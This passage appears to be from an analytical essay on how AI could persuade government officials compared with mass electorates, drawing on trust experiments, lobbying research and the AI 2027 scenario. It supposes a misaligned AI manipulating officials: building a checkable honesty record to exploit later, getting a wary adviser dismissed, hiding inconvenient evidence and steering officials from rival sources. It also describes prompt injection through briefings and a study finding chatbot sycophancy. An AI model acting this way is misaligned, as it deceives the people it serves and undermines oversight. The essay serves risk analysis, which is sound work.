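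Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many adopted the AI's answer to the final question in the first three experiments. "Unsure" participants discussed a question they had little confidence about. "Sure" participants had given the correct answer with 95 per cent confidence on average, so the AI was arguing for a wrong answer.

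| Participant's view of the final question | Learned the correct answers along the way | Persuaded by an AI that had always been right | Persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. People sometimes resisted a false answer in an early conversation but were just as willing to believe the AI in the last one. With feedback, they became much more wary of an AI that had been wrong, and two-thirds of those whose AI had been right gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain about.

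Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, the AI won over 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four correct answers it won over 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. But the first figure came mostly from conversations in which the AI argued for the truth, which made persuasion easier. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which it argued for true and false answers about equally often, a good record raised its success rate from 74 to 90 per cent.

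The third experiment also suggests that people can come to trust an AI more. Among participants who were sure of a correct answer, an AI that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent of those who knew its record and 38 per cent of those who did not. With about 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap, though Jones and colleagues had not planned this comparison. A confirmed record may make little difference to people who are unsure, because they already believe the AI, but a lot to people who hold a firm opinion.

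An official with a capable AI is in much the same position. The official soon finds out whether the AI drafted a good speech or correctly predicted a vote, but may not learn for years whether it was right about a rival country's weapons. An AI that was honest about everything the official could check would build a confirmed record of honesty, and could then use that record to influence the official on matters the official couldn't check.

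Getting caught may also reduce an AI's influence less than the weekly model assumes. When participants were unsure, 61 per cent still accepted the advice of an AI that they knew had been wrong four times in a row. They also struggled to tell why it had been wrong, rating honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. An official who catches a false claim may therefore assume it was a mistake and keep listening to the AI. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the AI, but those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better.

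All five conversations took place in one session and typically lasted a minute or two each. Nobody earned money for a correct answer. The questions were puzzles, such as how smooth the Earth would be if it were the size of a billiard ball. People care much less about such puzzles than about their party or their country, and officials would probably ask someone else before acting on advice about a weapon.

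### People who already know each other

In the fourth experiment, a record of accuracy helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. An AI that had been right every time persuaded 90 per cent of people, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. But the human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the question and sometimes invented facts to support a correct answer, so being right may not have earned them much trust. Earlier research reviewed by Jones and colleagues generally found that people rely more on human advisers who have been accurate.

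Those experiments still provide little evidence about colleagues who have worked together for years. The closest evidence comes from research on lobbying, where knowing a legislator was a more reliable way to get heard than to win agreement. Officials who consult an AI every day already listen to it, so the human evidence leaves open how much the AI would also gain from being familiar.

### Would officials treat an AI like a technical adviser?

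Writers on AI risk disagree about whether powerful misaligned AIs would be extremely persuasive. Those who think so usually imagine AIs that outperform humans at all remote work. They argue that a series of slightly surprising claims could be enough, so such an AI would not need to convince anyone of anything absurd. They also argue that officials who came to trust the AI through its useful work would trust it on claims they cannot check.

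Suppose an AI wants a minister to dismiss a loyal adviser who distrusts it. Over a month, the minister hears from the AI that the adviser is disloyal, reads a critical report, receives complaints from voters and listens to a worried colleague. The minister starts with a 5 per cent suspicion and thinks each of these signs is three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal as if the adviser is loyal. If the four signs were independent, they would multiply the odds by 81 and raise the suspicion to 81 per cent. If the AI was behind all four, they count as one sign and should raise it only to 14 per cent. The minister could reason soundly and still reach the higher figure by not knowing that the signs had the same source.

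The main objection is that governments already have advisers like this. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics bias their advice. Politicians trust some of them too much and others too little, but they rarely find any of them irresistible, and democracies have survived. On this view, an AI would have a good deal of influence, but other advisers would keep it in check. Developers would also try to constrain what their AIs said about the most important questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

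Defenders of the original argument reply that no human expert has ever done so many jobs at once. The AI would be a secretary as well as an adviser, choosing which documents the minister saw and summarising the rest, and it could do this for most of a government. Human advisers have been relatively harmless, they argue, because politicians still judged for themselves who was telling the truth and why. Politicians would hand that work over to AI too, and officials who refused would fall behind those who agreed. Developers' restrictions might work, but in a scenario that begins with a misaligned AI, developers have already failed to control something important.

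Much of the disagreement is about how capable the AI is. The comparison with technical advisers fits AIs whose work human experts can still follow, since a minister can ask a second expert to look for mistakes. It fits much less well once nobody can follow the work without an AI's help. The two sides come close to agreeing about systems as capable as Agent-5. Sceptics accept that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to such a system on every question of strategy, but would call this deference to competence rather than persuasion. People may also simply come to rely on an adviser. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which people who trusted a chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it.

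The other assumption is that no rival adviser pushes the official back. In the weekly model, a rival who moved the official back 2 points every week would lower the ceiling from 25 points to 15 (3 ÷ 0.2), and an equally persuasive one would cancel the effect. People who use an AI don't necessarily stop seeking other advice. In the Chinese vaccine trial, 49 per cent of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional, compared with 18 per cent of those without it. But that chatbot's makers wanted parents to get good advice, whereas a misaligned AI would have reasons to steer officials away from anyone likely to contradict it.

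A government could instead consult competing AIs, which might expose each other's false claims. This works only if the AIs do not share an interest in deceiving their users and can see enough of each other's work to find the errors. The official must then decide which AI to believe, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people choose badly unless they later learn who was right.

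## What AI can amplify in each kind of persuasion

Lobbyists and election campaigns have to obtain their audience's time, attention and other inputs to persuasion separately. An AI that advises an official every day already has that official's time and attention. AI makes some inputs very easy to obtain and leaves others as scarce as before. The table compares eight inputs for a campaign aimed at millions of voters and for a persuader who needs to win over a few particular officials.

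| Input | Millions of voters | A few officials | Where AI probably helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing messages | Campaigns need enormous numbers | A few good memos are enough | Voters |
| Tailoring | Campaigns know little about each voter | Speeches, votes and emails reveal a lot about each person | Officials |
| Attention | Scarce, but spread over millions of people | A few hours at most | Neither, since AI creates no extra hours |
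| Access | Anyone can buy advertisements or send texts | Depends on connections, or on the official choosing to use an AI | Officials, for whoever controls their AI |
| Trust | Usually a single talk with a stranger | Can grow over months of useful work | Officials |
| Feedback on what works | Thousands of results | A handful of decisions | Voters |
| Secrecy | Somebody will notice a large campaign | A private effort may stay hidden | Officials |
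| Cost of failure | One lost vote | One complaint can end the effort | Voters |

Cheap writing matters more in mass persuasion because lobbyists could already afford good writers. A firm that wants to persuade one minister can pay an expert to spend a week on a memo, and AI saves it a few thousand dollars. Paying canvassers $25 an hour to hold two million 14-minute conversations would cost about $12 million. Chen and colleagues paid 5 cents per conversation to run their chatbot, and at that rate the same conversations would cost $100,000, plus the cost of recruiting two million willing people.

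Trust is harder to classify, because people can trust an AI without doing what it recommends. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or no adviser. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic (inclined to flatter). Donations did not differ between the three groups. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot did raise donations, perhaps because it was campaigning for a charity instead of giving advice. An official's good opinion of an AI is therefore weak evidence that the AI will change the official's decisions.

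### Why a thousand copies barely help with one official

One copy of an AI, holding one conversation at a time, would need 53 years to complete the two million conversations. A thousand copies would need less than three weeks, if enough people wanted to talk. But running more copies doesn't get the persuader more time with an official who can spare only an hour a day.

The extra copies can only help prepare for that hour. Suppose each copy drafts one argument and the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve. The best of ten drafts will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2, so the first ten copies contribute almost as much as the next 990. The persuader must also recognise the best draft, which requires knowing what this official finds convincing.

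Officials leave a much larger public record than most voters, so an AI has more material about them to draw on. Helm, Chen and colleagues, in *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress*, gave a language model the tweets of individual members of Congress. It produced new tweets that were largely indistinguishable from the members' real ones, and the researchers used the generated tweets to predict how members would vote. NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (2026) reports that Congressman Jake Auchincloss's office built a bot from everything he has published, to keep track of his positions. A lobbyist could build much the same bot from the same writings.

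Predicting a vote is easier than finding out what would change it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) describes a simulation of European Parliament votes that scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Most members of most parliaments vote with their party, so a model can do well by learning the party lines. A persuader needs to know when a member would break with the party, which public statements may not reveal. Private messages might, which is why Agent-5's access to company email is a big advantage in the AI 2027 scenario.

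Choosing the right person to persuade can increase the chance of success more than improving the argument. Suppose an argument makes any committee member 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, and the persuader has time to meet only one member. If that member's vote has a 10 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, the meeting raises the chance of approval by 1 percentage point. If the persuader instead meets a member whose vote has a 60 per cent chance of deciding it, the same argument raises the chance of approval by 6 points.

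### Learning from success and failure

Suppose one message persuades 10 per cent of voters and another persuades 11 per cent. A campaign would need to try each message on about 15,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could do this in a day. An ordinary campaign would struggle, since even the Wisconsin texting effort produced only about 10,000 conversations. Campaigns also see what people type but not how they vote, so they may end up choosing messages that win polite agreement rather than votes.

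A persuader with ten officials cannot run this kind of test. Suppose five officials hear one argument and five hear another, and the first argument wins over four while the second wins over only one. If the arguments were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about 21 per cent of the time. The officials also differ from each other much more than two random halves of an electorate do. One may care about farming and another about losing a primary, so a persuader who succeeds with the first learns little about how to approach the second. Some Brazilian officials in Hjort and colleagues' experiment even moved away from the evidence they saw.

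An AI that works for an official every day gets more feedback than a lobbyist, because it makes many small suggestions that the official accepts or rejects. A few hundred suggestions might be enough to show whether the official prefers numbers or anecdotes. They would reveal much less about how the official will react to a request to give up an important safeguard, since that request may come only once. A system that served thousands of officials could combine the feedback from all of them, which would make persuading officials more like persuading the public.

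### What happens when somebody reports it

If each official a persuader approaches has a 5 per cent chance of recognising and reporting the manipulation, the chance of at least one report is 40 per cent with ten officials (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 79 per cent with thirty. One report can expose the whole effort, because the other officials will reconsider what they heard and investigators will know whose messages to read.

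Mass persuaders cannot expect to go unreported. If only one person in a thousand complains, a campaign that holds 10,000 conversations will almost certainly get a complaint, so it has to use methods that still work once people know about them. Most failures also do the campaign little harm, since a voter who dislikes the chatbot can stop replying without affecting anyone else's conversation.

An AI caught deceiving an official may have more to lose than a human lobbying firm would. The firm can dismiss the lobbyist and apologise. If developers find one copy of an AI deceiving an official, they have reason to distrust every copy, and they may be able to check stored conversations. Running more copies would then create more chances to be caught.

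All this assumes that the official notices something worth reporting. Advice that leaves out an inconvenient study looks like ordinary advice, and in AI 2027, Agent-5 mostly uses methods like this. Institutions may also fail to check how their staff use AI. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) found that most congressional staff it interviewed did not know the rules on AI, and nobody could name a staffer either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. One office revealed its use of a chatbot only because a staffer pasted "Claude responded" into the public summary of an amendment. That broke no rule, but more careful use could easily pass unnoticed.

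### Sanders and Schneier's warning about key people

In January 2023, when most commentators worried about floods of fake comments, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that elite persuasion was the greater danger. In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, they called fake comments "just the beginning". They expected AI to map political networks and find the member of Congress with the most leverage over a policy. It could then send chatbot-written messages, first to undecided members of the relevant committee and then to members of the majority party as the bill approached a full vote.

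Their essay *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, published two months later, describes how this might work for "microlegislation", small changes to a bill that benefit a narrow interest. One program would draft millions of possible amendments and estimate whether a human reader would notice their effect. Another would calculate how much each amendment would earn the client, and a third would work out how to get the best one passed. As evidence that the last step is possible, the essay cites the political scientist Amy McKay's study of 564 amendments to the 2009 health care bill and the positions of 866 lobbying groups. McKay found that groups' donations to senators on the committee helped predict which amendments passed, but this doesn't show that a program could get an amendment passed.

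Sanders and Schneier expected AI to help those who already had access and money. They did not expect it to replace lobbyists, because it could supply neither. They also described how extra copies could help with elite persuasion by working on many small groups of officials at once. Human lobbyists tend to concentrate on Congress or a single state. AI could help one client follow bills and plan campaigns in dozens of state legislatures, where winning a seat often costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions. Legislators would have no more time than before, but the client could reach many more of them.

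The Belfer Center's *We Don't Need to Reinvent our Democracy to Save it from AI* describes AI as a tool that people direct, much like a hired lobbyist, and therefore recommends familiar remedies such as limits on donations, disclosure of lobbying and help for ordinary people who want to contact their representatives. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* recommends more time between amendments and votes, so that somebody can find out whom a clause benefits. Disclosure rules would be less effective against an AI that pursued its own goals from inside a government, since it would have no client to disclose.

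Firms advertise lobbying tools for much more routine work than the 2023 forecast predicted. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, lobbyists said AI helped them monitor hearings and analyse bills, but several would resist using it to write legislation. A sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs* (2026), promotes software for writing weekly client reports. GovBuddy's *How Government Relations Teams Use AI to Reduce Policy Blind Spots* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says AI is giving lobbyists "their mornings back" rather than replacing them.

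Vendors would probably advertise a tool that reliably changed officials' minds, although a firm that had built one for its own use might keep quiet. Tools that reduce paperwork may still increase lobbying. A lobbyist who saves ten hours a week can spend them asking for meetings, but if every lobbyist does so, officials will get more requests without having more time to meet.

Sanders and Schneier's later work gives more weight to AI's benefits. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), a summary of their book *Rewiring Democracy*, they write that people can use AI both for and against the public interest. In an interview with Jacobsen, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders said that AI could help legislators with few staff to draft bills that come with fewer obligations than a lobbyist's draft. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists gain influence by doing legislators'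 work for them, an AI that does the same work would reduce that influence, though some of it might pass to the company that makes the AI.

Schneier also warned in the interview that nobody can yet trust an AI's output when it reads material from outsiders. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document so that the AI follows them instead of its user. A lobbyist who couldn't get a meeting might try this in a briefing that an official's AI assistant would summarise. The tactic would be dangerous for a firm with a reputation to protect, because the document would be evidence of the deception.

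### Officials who already ask an AI

Officials have begun to use AI often, which gives it the kind of access to them that lobbyists pay for. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten American policymakers use AI at least once a day, while Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) puts the figure for American adults at 24 per cent in February 2026. The surveys may have asked different questions, but the gap is large. The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44 per cent of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 per cent a year earlier.

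The US House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to The Washington Post. Fortune reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon's AI platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million. Britain's tax authority has given staff 29,000 Copilot licences, according to Horton's *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (2026), which quotes the authority's head of AI. Worldwide, 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI, according to preliminary figures in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which adds that much of the use is informal and undeclared.

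These numbers count any use of AI, from checking spelling to military planning. Policymakers in the Axios survey most commonly used it for background research, at 42 per cent. Only 30 per cent of Republicans and 23 per cent of Democrats found AI helpful in shaping their perspectives. Senator Angus King used Claude on his phone during a hearing to get figures on wind and solar power, but told NOTUS that "you have to be careful" with its analysis. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about health policy on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert.

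AI can also influence officials who never ask it for an opinion. The Washington Post found that one House subcommittee used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. The choice of witnesses affects which arguments the members hear. Congressman Cleo Fields does not use AI, but his press secretary does, so AI can still influence him through someone he trusts, perhaps without anyone in the office thinking of it as an adviser.

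Congress has not given AI anything like Agent-5's position. House rules forbid staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot or to let one finalise legislation, though enforcement is weak. Copilot will not write criticism of parties or politicians. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices can use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. The restriction limits what an AI could do in a senator's office, but it also leaves senators with less experience of the systems they may have to regulate.

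Today's assistants also tend to support what their users already think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments for a participant's initial leaning than arguments against it. An assistant like this would be poor at changing a reluctant general's mind, but it could be quite good at keeping a president on a course he already favoured, even if no one designed it to do that.

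An outside lobbyist can't tell an official's AI assistant what to recommend, but the assistant's developer has much more control over it. In the year to March 2026, nearly 90% of House offices' spending on AI products named in their accounts went to ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *What Is Congress's Favorite AI Tool?*. The total was only $113,740, and it left out the Senate, free accounts and AI included in larger software contracts, so ChatGPT's share of use is unknown. Still, a few companies supply most of the assistants, and a flaw or bias in one assistant could affect many offices.

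A case from November 2026 shows how AI can advise on its own regulation. A staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, used Claude to build a program that read lawmakers' posts and drafted lines for Jeffries. *Democrats’ AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that after a researcher left Anthropic, Claude's developer, with a public warning about AI, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" instead of a bill. It also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. A human strategist might have given the same cautious advice, so it is not evidence that Claude was protecting Anthropic, but an official who received such advice would find it hard to tell whether it reflected caution or bias.

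### Rivals with their own AI

An official who suspects an AI assistant of bias can ask another one. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes making this a general defence. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an analyser only slightly less capable.

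Buterin accepts that equipping everybody with an analyser would be very difficult in the time AI 2027 allows. He thinks equipping decision-makers would be enough, such as politicians, civil servants and some company employees, many of whom already consult several AIs. Elite persuasion is efficient because it involves few people, and that would also make this defence practical. Ten officials need only ten good analysers, while protecting an electorate requires millions of people to install one and pay attention to it.

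The analyser could help without being as capable as the persuader. If it catches only 30 per cent of misleading claims and an official hears ten of them, the chance that it catches at least one is 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This figure holds only if the analyser's chance of catching each claim is independent of whether it catches the others. An analyser with similar training to the persuader might miss all ten for the same reason, and one that got its facts from the persuader would have nothing to check them against.

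Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, replied that in its race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he predicts that no one could build the analysers before 2028, when OpenBrain and its AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried. The researcher Abram Demski added in the comments that AI would build the defensive tools, and that the best AIs in the story are all allied, so they could fail to produce the tools that mattered or produce bad ones.

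Tom Davidson, another researcher, was more hopeful. If human experts thought of a good defence that the AI had left out, the omission would be suspicious, and developers could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted that the experts would ever agree that an omission was deliberate, because an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that threatened it, and reasonable people would disagree about why.

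Buterin's defence therefore looks strongest against a human persuader or a moderately capable AI, when officials can still get independent help. It is weakest in the race ending. An official who wanted independent help would have to arrange it before relying on a single AI system, and would need sources of information that the system did not control.

Human opponents also help defend against persuasion, and they are probably more common in mass persuasion. A candidate's rival sees the candidate's advertisements and has a strong reason to answer them. Private chatbot conversations weaken this protection because the rival can't see each one, but voters will usually still hear the other side during a campaign. An official deciding an obscure issue may hear only one side, as legislators may have in Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills.

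AI policy is no longer obscure, but the lobbying on it is lopsided. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists work on AI. Their number rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, and 91 of the 100 organisations that hired the most were business interests, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Businesses often disagree with each other, for instance when an AI company and its customers want different rules on liability. They are less likely to disagree about whether to slow the technology down, so an official might hear from dozens of lobbyists without meeting anyone who argues for a pause.

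### From leaders to the public and back

Persuading a leader can also help persuade the public, because people sometimes adopt the positions of politicians they support. If a leader has 20 million supporters, half of them hear about a change of position, and 4 per cent of those follow it, the leader has moved 400,000 people. A chatbot that persuaded 5 per cent of the people it talked to would need eight million conversations to persuade as many. At the Wisconsin reply rate of about 0.9 per cent, starting that many conversations would take nearly 900 million texts.

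These numbers are invented. The share of supporters who follow the leader could be much smaller on an issue they care about, and some would abandon the leader. Agreement between leaders and supporters is weak evidence of influence, since leaders often adopt positions their supporters already hold. This route also ends the secrecy of private persuasion, because the leader has to announce the new position and opponents can then attack it.

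Leaders themselves may also use AI to persuade the public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. The cost rises faster than the size of the change, so moving opinion by ten points costs more than twice as much as moving it by five. The group pays only if the policy is worth more to it than the persuasion costs.

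For example, suppose a policy is worth 1 unit to the group and shifting public support costs 100 × (change in support)². Moving support by 10 percentage points then costs 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the group will never pay to move it further. If AI cuts all costs to a quarter, the limit doubles to 20 points. The group can then afford to win a majority for a policy that starts with 35 per cent support, which it couldn't before.

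In the model, a single ruling group prefers a divided public because it doesn't know which policy it will want next year. Reversing a policy that 80 per cent of people support would require moving opinion by 30 points, which is too expensive even at the lower cost, but a small push in either direction is enough when support is near 50 per cent. Cheaper persuasion therefore moves society more quickly towards an even split. When two rival groups take turns in power, each also has a reason to build a majority too large for the other to overturn, so cheaper persuasion can either increase or reduce division.

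Kunievsky's results follow from assumptions, not from data on real governments. One of the most important is that public opinion stays where the ruling group puts it until somebody spends resources to move it again. If opinion drifts back as quickly as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, leaders gain little by shaping it years in advance and would do better to wait until just before they need a majority. The model also leaves out who persuaded the leaders. An AI that had won over a ruling group could use all the schools, media and advertising the group controls, much as Agent-5 helps the chief executive in Kastner's story.

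The public also influences leaders. Mesa reports that Democrats made scepticism about AI part of their successful campaign in the November 2026 midterms, and that Jeffries spent much of the autumn calling for regulation. Anyone trying to persuade him in private to drop the idea would have to offer him something that outweighed the anger of voters who expected regulation.

Leaders feel public pressure only if they know about it, and congressional offices already use AI to sort mail from constituents. An AI assistant that played down angry letters could weaken that pressure without changing any voter's mind.
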